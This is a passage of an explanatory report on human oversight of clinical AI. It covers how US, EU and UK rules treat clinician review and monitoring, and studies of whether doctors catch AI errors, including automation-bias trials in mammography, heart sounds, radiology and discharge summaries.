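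Bergman accepts autonomy because helping existing doctors work faster can add only as much capacity as the number of doctors allows. Wachter supports the licence even though he expects the best care to come from doctors aided by AI, and has called AI-only care medicine's "economy class". The two positions are compatible because a patient whose rural clinic has lost its last doctor may be choosing between AI-only care and a drive of several hours.

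### Where they agree

None of these writers defends sign-off by someone who hasn't thought about the case. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, combines the doctors' argument that accountability can't be automated with the critics' argument that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made. The supporters of autonomy also want someone to be answerable, since Bergman would give real responsibility to the institution that deploys the AI. The American College of Physicians, which wants AI kept in a supporting role, also considers governance by local health organisations essential, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

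The dispute over autonomy is also narrower than it appears. Parsons and Rodman's argument is compatible with a programme in which AI reads mammograms alone and a doctor decides with each patient what to do about a cancer. They disagree with Emanuel and colleagues mainly over treatment. Emanuel and colleagues count it a success when AI prescribes what the guidelines recommend, whereas Parsons and Rodman think departing from the guidelines is often good medicine. A study that scores doctors on how closely they follow guidelines will count their good departures as errors.

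### What they disagree about

Some of the remaining disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give a patient's wish for a human decision when the AI's would be more accurate. Most of the rest is about five questions of fact.

- Do clinicians catch the AI's errors? Price says that they often don't. The critics also worry about opposite failings. Abulibdeh and colleagues fear that clinicians defer to the AI too readily, while Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which people, and experts most of all, override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. Both can be true, if clinicians accept the wrong outputs and reject the right ones.

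- Do a clinician and AI together do better than either alone? *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI. If the meta-analysis is right, the answer depends on which of the two is better to begin with, so it may differ between mammograms and emergency triage, and may change as models improve.

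- Is there time to check? More staff could give a screening service time for careful review, if someone paid for them. They would help much less in an emergency where treatment has to begin within minutes.

- Does monitoring work? Hospitals that take over the duty of safety need it, and so do experts who audit an autonomous system. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, is pessimistic about the present American system. He cites a study of incident reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, in which five devices accounted for 98% of the reports and most descriptions of the error said only "malfunction". His own long-term proposal would need something far better.

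- Who bears the cost? Clinicians who must check everything pay in time and in legal risk. Hospitals pay for monitoring, and Price notes that American insurers rarely reimburse it, so poorer hospitals may be unable to afford it and richer ones may have little incentive to do it. Patients go without care if the rules require a specialist whom they can't reach. If the AI harms them, they may struggle to get compensation, partly because they may never learn that it influenced their care.

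## What regulators require of makers, hospitals and clinicians

Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have not fully adopted any of the three views. Most of their rules apply to the companies that make clinical AI. Hospitals have fewer duties, and very few laws require clinicians to review AI output. A company can face penalties for breaking a statute or regulation, but it can depart from a regulator's guidance if it obeys the underlying law another way. Proposals are not binding until lawmakers or regulators adopt them.

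### When American software escapes regulation

The FDA can regulate clinical software only if it counts as a medical device. In 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded some of the software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria in the statute. A product escapes regulation only if it meets all of them:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as an electrocardiogram trace.
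2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the first criterion, software that reads mammograms or brain scans is always a device, however carefully a radiologist checks its output. The exemption matters most for diagnostic support that works from written records, including some language models. For example, the FDA would not regulate a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, but it would if the program also analysed the image.

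The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring clinician review, but it concerns the design of the software. The FDA recommends that makers state which patients the product is for, explain how they developed and tested it, and show the user any missing or unexpected patient data. Makers don't have to show that doctors read any of this. Exempt software also needs no FDA clearance, and the agency's incident reporting rules for devices don't cover it, so the clinician's check may be the only one it gets. Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider this arrangement fragile.

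Software for urgent decisions can't use the exemption. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA excluded such software under the third criterion. In January 2026 it moved the exclusion to the fourth, as the law firm Covington explains in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The FDA now reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias grows when people must act fast. Covington notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision is "time critical".

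In the guidance's examples, whether a program can stay outside regulation depends on how urgent the decision is. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can stay outside, unless it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. So can a program that recommends care for chronic back pain, but not one for back pain after an injury. The guidance has no similar test for workload, so software for routine decisions can stay unregulated even if the doctors who use it have two minutes per patient.

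The guidance also relaxes the third criterion. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction normally fails it, because such software directs the doctor. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. It expects a professional to review and finalise the recommendation. A doctor who receives a single answer has less to compare than one who receives a list, so the FDA relies more on that review, which nobody monitors.

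### What the FDA demands before and after release

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of the radiology company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from this requirement under certain conditions. These included software that diagnoses suspected cancers and software that triages scans. Makers would have assessed the risk of their own products and decided whether their plans for monitoring them after release were proportionate.

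On 1 April 2026, the FDA denied a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency argued that a company with one clearance may still lack the skills to develop the next product. It had looked at several years of cleared applications for one type of detection software, all of which it had put on hold at some stage for reasons that included poor performance tests or results. Many of these applications came from makers that already had a similar product on the market. The agency also cited the limitations of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

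The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice, from the images or through routine testing, any change that made the software less safe. The correct diagnosis is often unknown when a radiologist reads a scan, and it may stay unknown until the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, Carey reports, a physician needs a biopsy to be certain whether a flagged mammogram is a false alarm.

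The agency therefore won't accept a radiologist's check in place of testing before sale, although Congress accepted a similar check for software that works from text. The difference makes some sense, because a doctor can look up whether a guideline recommends an antibiotic but not whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. It is harder to defend for a language model that weighs 20 findings in a patient's notes, because the model's stated reasons can look sound even when its diagnosis is wrong.

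After a device is released, the main binding duty is to report harm. When makers learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, they must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the maker within 10 working days, and serious injuries to the maker. These duties begin only when someone suspects the device, and staff may record a tumour missed by software only as a late diagnosis.

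The FDA can also order a maker to carry out surveillance of a device whose failure would probably have serious consequences for health, and it can make surveillance a condition for a whole type of device. But it has no general rule that makers of AI must measure accuracy in the hospitals that use their products. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged makers to include a performance monitoring plan when they apply to sell an AI device. In September 2025 it issued a request for public comment, which created no duties, on how makers and hospitals measure real-world performance, how they detect drift, and what should trigger a closer look.

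### Planned changes and the June 2026 order

A maker normally has to submit a new application to the FDA before it significantly changes a cleared device. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what performance the new version must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024, but most makers of AI devices don't use them, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

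These plans govern changes to the software and don't detect drift, such as the shift that sharply increased recalls at the London screening services. A maker could include a new threshold in its plan, but someone would still have to notice that the old one had stopped working.

In June 2026 the FDA published an order on radiology software with such plans in the Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). The order wrote into the Code of Federal Regulations a February 2023 decision on a Caption Health product that estimates how well the heart pumps. That decision had placed the product in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The order covers only software that takes measurements from images, and new products of this type still need 510(k) clearance.

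The conditions attached to the class are binding, and some would help a radiologist review the output. The eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* requires makers to test on data they did not use in development. The test data must include enough cases from important groups, including those defined by how staff acquired the images, to estimate performance in each. A similar test for mammography software could expose the kind of weakness Blum and colleagues found with Philips machines. The label must also describe when the software may fail, give its version history, and explain how the maker will tell users about changes. But the regulation doesn't require anyone to review each measurement, log each output or check accuracy continuously after release.

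### American laws that require a clinician

The FDA regulates products and leaves most of the practice of medicine to the states. Texas has one of the broadest state rules on clinician review. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations only if they review all the records created with it, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also disclose their use of AI to patients. The statute sets no minimum time for the review, and it is unclear how it would apply to software that creates no record in the patient's file, such as a program that only reorders a radiologist's queue.

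Other states have narrower rules, none of which requires a radiologist to check a mammogram. In California, an insurer can't let AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. California also requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. Illinois requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates in mental health therapy.

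Regulations under an older federal law, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, so an American clinic could not adopt the Dutch researchers' rule, which would let AI alone clear some women. Each clinic must also follow up its positive mammograms, compare them with biopsy results, and analyse the figures at least once a year for each physician and for the clinic as a whole. Because this audit covers physicians' readings, it would reveal a fault in the AI only if physicians had accepted the AI's errors often enough to change their own results.

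Stricter rules, such as Utah's draft definition of meaningful review, are still proposals. *AI in Healthcare*, a study for Virginia's state legislature, recommends specific requirements for humans in the loop, including training for the people who oversee AI. It also recommends requiring organisations that use AI to report serious incidents throughout a product's life.

### The European Union's AI Act

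The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require more of hospitals than US federal law does. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in this group. The rules were due to apply to these devices from August 2027. A 2026 package of amendments called the Omnibus kept medical devices under the rules but delayed the start to 2 August 2028. A product already on sale by then will generally be exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

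Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The Act doesn't list what a medical system must record. A useful log for breast screening would include the score, the threshold and the software version for each mammogram.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, where many missed cancers are found only at the next round, years later. By then, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have lost the AI's recommendation, unless it had also stored the result in the patient's record.

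Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. A human in the loop would satisfy this, and a human on the loop might too, since the Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for other uses, including cancer diagnosis.

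Article 26 requires the hospital, which the Act calls a deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not include time, which van de Sande and colleagues count among the conditions for meaningful oversight, though a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of support. The hospital must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system as those instructions describe, and pass relevant information to the maker. If the hospital has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the maker and the authorities and suspend the system's use.

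Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the maker to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of the data can come from hospitals. The maker must follow a written plan, but the Act doesn't specify how often to analyse the data. A yearly analysis could be enough to comply for one product, while a riskier one might need much more frequent checks.

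Until August 2028, most of the EU's monitoring requirements for clinical AI come from its Medical Device Regulation. Makers must run a surveillance system for each device and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. Makers of higher-risk devices must also update a safety report at least once a year. The AI Act lets makers include the monitoring it requires in the same surveillance system, so its largest new requirements are automatic logs and explicit duties for hospitals.

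Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Exceptions include decisions made with the patient's explicit consent. The right could restrict a hospital that let AI alone decide on treatment, but it doesn't specify how carefully a doctor must check an AI's recommendation.

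### The United Kingdom's plans

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Makers who sell devices in Great Britain must follow a surveillance plan and report serious incidents, under rules the government tightened in June 2025. Many AI products are in Class I, the lowest risk class, in which makers declare their own compliance. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that this leaves limited understanding of the risks to patients, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. In the Commission's earlier research, 65% of respondents thought surveillance after release needed to improve.

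The Commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026. One is staged authorisation, under which a new model would start work under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in real use. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026), from Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. HTN adds that the first hospitals would have to show that they were ready for AI. Staged authorisation resembles the licence that Bergman and colleagues propose, but it is meant to get new products to patients sooner, and a fully authorised product could still require a doctor to approve each output.

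The Commission also wants devices monitored throughout their working lives, because a product may perform differently after its initial approval if it changes or moves to another hospital. Makers would report on performance more regularly and have a set way to report deterioration. The MHRA could fine those who broke the law, and the public could look up safety information about a device. These measures would give the regulator a better view of AI across the country, but they would protect an individual patient only if the figures arrived and someone acted on them before another wrong output caused harm.

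The Commission's view of responsibility is close to that of the critics of clinician review. It recommends that contracts between makers and health care providers state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as HTN quotes it. It also supports meaningful human oversight, but neither the MHRA's summary nor HTN's describes a rule that a clinician must review every output.

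The government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Acceptance doesn't make them law, and some of the commitments are cautious. For example, the government will "explore" staged authorisation (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026). The MHRA has promised draft guidance by the end of December 2026 on how makers should manage changes to AI devices. In 2027 it will consult on which software counts as a device and how to classify it (Patient Safety Learning, *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026). A timetable for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

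The MHRA will test ways to monitor AI in the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which makers try out products with regulators and health care providers. That phase will focus on monitoring products after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Hospitals will need staff to do this. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, told the MHRA that the real test will be whether the health service has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

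### Does any regime require real-time auditing?

No. None of these regimes contains a general requirement to audit clinical AI in real time. The EU comes closest with its combination of logs, monitoring by hospitals and a duty to suspend a risky system, but it sets no deadline for finding a fault. The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Status | Review of every case | Logs of outputs | Monitoring over time |
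|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Binding | No | No general duty | Incident reports, and surveillance if the FDA orders it |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Guidance | No, but the software should make review possible | No | No |
| US mammography rules | Binding | Yes, a physician reads each mammogram | No, only records of physicians' results | Analysis at least once a year |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Binding | Yes, for records created with AI | No | No |
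| EU AI Act | Binding on devices from August 2028 | No, but people must be able to oversee and override | Yes, kept for at least six months | Yes, by makers and hospitals |
| British device rules | Binding | No | No general duty | Yes, by makers |
| UK Commission's recommendations | Accepted, not yet law | No such rule in the published summaries | Regular performance reports | Yes, throughout the device's life |

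The recall surge in London, which the researchers caught within weeks, shows how much the missing deadline matters. An American clinic could wait for its yearly analysis without breaking the mammography rules, though its radiologists would probably notice the extra work long before then. In the EU after August 2028, the maker's instructions would largely determine how soon a hospital had to look for faults in the maker's own product. A hospital would break the law if it failed to follow an instruction to count recalls every week, but if the instructions mentioned only an annual review, it could comply and still miss the surge for months.

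## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Both the American exemption for decision-support software and the EU's AI Act rely on clinicians having a fair chance of recognising a wrong output. Researchers have tested whether they do, mostly by showing clinicians wrong outputs and counting how many they accept.

Automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to miss something the AI did not flag. Missed findings are harder to guard against, because a flag at least shows the radiologist where to look. Researchers still quote a phrase from the 1990s that describes people using the machine "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing", meaning that they take its answer as a shortcut and look less carefully themselves.

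In one of the best-known experiments, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. With correct suggestions, the least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 82%. With wrong suggestions, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, adds that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. Sánchez treats the evidence of harm as preliminary because it comes from studies that were small or lacked random assignment.

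### An AI that gradually failed

A system in use can also get worse over time, and a doctor might be expected to notice that even if they miss individual errors. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with heart sounds. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents (qualified doctors still in specialist training) and 11 experienced doctors.

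Each participant listened to 40 recordings and classified each one as normal or abnormal. An AI gave its own answer, and the researchers told everyone that it had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact they had scripted its answers so that it got steadily worse over four blocks of ten recordings:

| Block | AI correct | Participants correct, with the AI's help |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
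| 2 | 60% | More than the AI, but less than people without AI |
| 3 | 50% | More than the AI, but less than people without AI |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

In the last block the AI was wrong every time, and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with it was right. Participants got about 58% of the recordings right, which means they must have followed the AI's wrong advice on the other 42%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and a participant who realised the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer each time.

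After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

The participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, from 3.39 to 3.04. Half of them had to give a first answer before seeing the AI's. These first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but confidence in them fell sooner than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The same could easily happen in a clinic, because a doctor who keeps disagreeing with a respected AI system often can't find out quickly which of them is wrong.

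Cognitive forcing, the idea behind the sequential workflow in radiology, means making people answer before they see the AI's answer. The researchers expected it to help participants reject wrong answers, but it brought no overall improvement. In the last block, participants who answered first gave the right final answer only 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. Those who answered first often gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

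This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and nobody predicted the result. But it is a reason not to rely on reading order alone to protect patients. Showing the AI's answer late may also make it less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards.

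The heart-sound experiment has other limits. The participants had no patient to examine and no test results, whereas a cardiologist who doubts a murmur can order an ultrasound scan of the heart. The AI also failed faster than most real systems would. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, which may have confused people. This can't easily explain the whole result, though, because the first answers came from the same mismatched recordings and their accuracy did not fall significantly. A large share of the participants were students, but adjusting for experience did not change the findings.

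Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of whether oversight works. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants did worse than the AI alone in the first block, when the AI was good, and worse than they did without it in the other three, when it was bad.

### Wrong advice from a language model

The heart-sound AI gave a one-word answer, whereas a language model can give fluent reasons for its diagnosis. Those reasons give the doctor more to check, but they can also make a mistake more convincing.

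When doctors agree with a wrong AI, it may have misled them, or they may have made the same mistake independently because the case was hard. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. In some consultations, a diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, listened and displayed suggestions. In the rest, it ran in the background without showing the doctors anything. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without having seen it.

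When the AI was wrong, clinicians' answers matched its suggestion in 38.8% of cases when the suggestion was hidden and 55.8% when it was visible. The AI's influence therefore accounted for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). A study that didn't include the hidden condition might have attributed all 55.8% to the AI's influence.

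The assistant helped overall. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the unaided doctors could not look anything up, which they could do in a real clinic. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) also describes harm from wrong advice, in a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a right decision far more likely, but wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what people achieved with no AI. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained to use AI. Because all the physicians were trained, the trial can't show whether training reduced the problem.

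AI may also influence doctors through what they read. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a recent trial in which well-written summaries of nonexistent research readily persuaded acute care physicians to act on them. Good writing used to be a rough sign that someone competent had done the work, but doctors can no longer rely on it.

### Do explanations help?

If doctors accept wrong answers because they can't see how the AI reached them, showing the reasoning should help. The FDA's criterion on reviewing the basis for a recommendation depends on a similar assumption. Spitzer and colleagues tested this directly in a trial that gave 101 American radiologists and GPT-4 the same 20 cases. One group of radiologists worked without AI, while the others saw GPT-4's answers as a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

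Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats brought smaller gains that could be chance. The researchers also recorded how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI:

| What the radiologists saw | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 25–31% | 81–90% |
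| Five diagnoses, briefly justified | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 91–94% |

(The ranges arise because the explanation could be right or wrong separately from the diagnosis. For the list, the figures concern the diagnosis at the top.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who got a bare diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who could read the reasoning. Compared with the bare diagnosis, the reasoning mainly made radiologists more likely to accept correct advice. GPT-4 also did slightly better when it reasoned step by step. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, though this comparison leaves out the cases in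 which the format mattered most.

The poor result for the list is more surprising, because doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses and the FDA has generally been warier of software that gives one specific answer than of software that offers options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. If a brain scan shows a parasite but the list names four tumours and an abscess, a radiologist may choose carefully among those five and never consider a parasite.

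The trial needs repeating before anyone designs software around it. GPT-4 put the wrong diagnosis first in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always in the same ones. The trial also had no hidden AI of the kind Cusacovich and colleagues used, so some of the radiologists who matched a wrong diagnosis may have reached it themselves. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, in which case a doctor who checks it learns little about whether the diagnosis is right.

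### Which errors doctors catch in discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with real patients at a children's emergency department. Staff prepared each child's discharge summary from either the usual template or a language model's draft, assigned at random. The researchers analysed 117 summaries, 58 of them drafted by the model, and could compare the model's drafts with the versions that clinicians signed.

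The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements (82%) that the model had added without support in the child's record, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations (27%) that it had expanded wrongly. The numbers are small, but the gap is too wide to be plausibly due to chance.

The difference makes sense because a doctor who has just treated a child will probably notice a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to catch because it is usually a real medical term in a sensible place, so the doctor has to remember or look up what the original note meant. For instance, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' report that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

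The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the two kinds of summary equally well. So the trial shows that errors got past the reviewers, but not that they hurt anyone. In a department with sicker patients, expanding a drug abbreviation incorrectly could do much more harm.

Experience at the New York hospital system NYU Langone also suggests that a polished draft makes readers less vigilant. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents changed a smaller share of AI-drafted discharge summaries, and senior doctors who then read the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. If the hospital had measured only the residents' editing, it might have concluded that the drafts were good. It has since linked every fact in an AI summary to its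 source, which should make checking quicker.

Most hospitals know only about the errors that their doctors report. TechTarget reports that in one group of AI-generated discharge summaries, physicians flagged omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations, or invented content, in 2%. They judged that 88% of the summaries had no potential for harm. The true error rates may be higher, because doctors can flag only the errors they notice. Omissions may be the most undercounted, since nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

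Self-reported checking is even harder to interpret. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write up their consultations. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. The doctors who rarely correct anything may have better software, simpler cases or less time to read. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, although many respondents reported more errors when several people were in the room or the patient had a complicated history.

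### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also reject correct AI answers, although automation bias gets most of the attention. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI got nine recordings in ten right, and the average participant got about eight. Even if every participant accepted the AI's one mistake, they must also have rejected nearly one in ten of its correct answers to score that low. In the radiology trial, doctors who saw only the AI's diagnosis rejected it in 10–19% of the cases where it was right.

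In an older trial, physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and physicians with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it could have scored 16 points higher by copying its answers. The scores don't show whether they disbelieved it, asked it the wrong questions or hardly used it.

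That result became a standard argument against both AI assistance and human review, but it is now a poor guide to either. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks when they received case information in stages. They also cite more recent work suggesting that doctors benefit when they have training in AI or a structured way of working with it. Their own trial found a clear gain with GPT-4o. In screening, where the AI marks suspicious spots on images, doctors working with AI have done well in large trials.

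All these models are also old. If a newer model makes fewer diagnostic errors, doctors have fewer to catch, and each override is more likely to be a mistake. A doctor who rejected one in ten of GPT-4's answers might often have been right, but rejecting as many from a model that is wrong once in 100 cases would do more harm than good.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases. A clinician reviews every case and corrects 40% of the errors, but also changes 2% of the correct outputs to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors, of which the clinician corrects 20 and misses 30. The clinician also changes 19 of the 950 correct outputs to wrong ones. That leaves 49 errors, a rate of 4.9%, which is one error fewer than without review.

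In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the clinician corrects and *o* the share of correct outputs the clinician overturns, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*. The same clinician gets very different results with different systems:

| AI's error rate | Errors the clinician misses, per 1,000 cases | Errors the clinician adds, per 1,000 cases | Final error rate |
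|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 120 | 16 | 13.6% |
| 5% | 30 | 19 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 6 | 20 | 2.6% |

Review reduces the number of errors only if the AI's error rate is above *o*/(*o* + *c*), which here is about 4.8%. The same clinician, working with the same skill and care, prevents nearly a third of the errors with the weakest system but more than doubles the number of errors with the best one.

If the clinician caught 60% of the errors instead of 40%, the system with a 5% error rate would produce 39 final errors per 1,000 cases. If the clinician still caught 40% but overturned only 1% of the correct outputs instead of 2%, there would be about 40. Hospitals and regulators mostly try to make clinicians more suspicious of AI, which may raise both the catch rate and the rate of wrongful overrides. Raising the catch rate from 40% to 60% would not reduce total errors if wrongful overrides also rose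 from 2% to a little over 3%.

The calculation also suggests that a person should review only the cases in which the AI is less confident. The diagnostic agent that Bao and colleagues tested passed its 277 less confident cases to a clinician, and 67 of them were wrong. The hypothetical clinician would correct about 27 of those errors and add about four. The agent kept the other 269 cases and got four wrong. Reviewing those as well would correct one or two errors and add about five.

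The simple formula counts every error equally, although a missed stroke matters far more than an unnecessary scan. It also treats every rejected error as corrected. That is true when heart sounds have only two possible answers, but a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may well replace it with another wrong one. Finally, the formula assumes that the clinician's catch rate doesn't depend on the system's quality. Schlicker and colleagues note that staying vigilant is especially hard when a system has worked flawlessly, so clinicians may review the best systems least effectively.

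### What makes errors easier to notice

The most consistent finding is that clinicians catch an error more easily when it conflicts with something they already know or can quickly look up. This would explain the difference between invented statements and wrong abbreviations in the children's summaries. It is also a reason to give reviewers the patient's record and an easy way to trace each claim, as NYU Langone now does, although the hospital has not yet shown that its links help reviewers catch more errors.

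Experience helps in some tasks. The most experienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography study resisted wrong suggestions much better than the least experienced, though they still graded fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. Liu and colleagues report that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. But experience made no difference with heart sounds, so a hospital can't assume that a senior doctor's signature is a reliable check. The senior doctors at NYU Langone also had the advantage of reviewing notes that a resident had already reviewed.

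In the radiology trial, doctors followed wrong advice about half as often, or less, when the software showed one diagnosis instead of five.

Answering before seeing the AI's output, a form of cognitive forcing, did not help with heart sounds, and training in AI did not stop wrong advice from misleading doctors. Both might work better in other settings. Schlicker and colleagues want more trials of cognitive forcing with images and treatment plans, and with people trained specifically for oversight. For now, neither method gives a hospital good reason to assume that its clinicians will catch errors.

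A hospital can measure what share of AI errors its clinicians catch by comparing the AI's unedited drafts with the final records, as Yesil recommends. Unlike a count of edits, this comparison shows which errors survived review. It works for discharge summaries because the correct answer is usually in the patient's notes, but there is no similarly quick way to check a cleared mammogram.

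## Cancer screening: how many human readers are needed?

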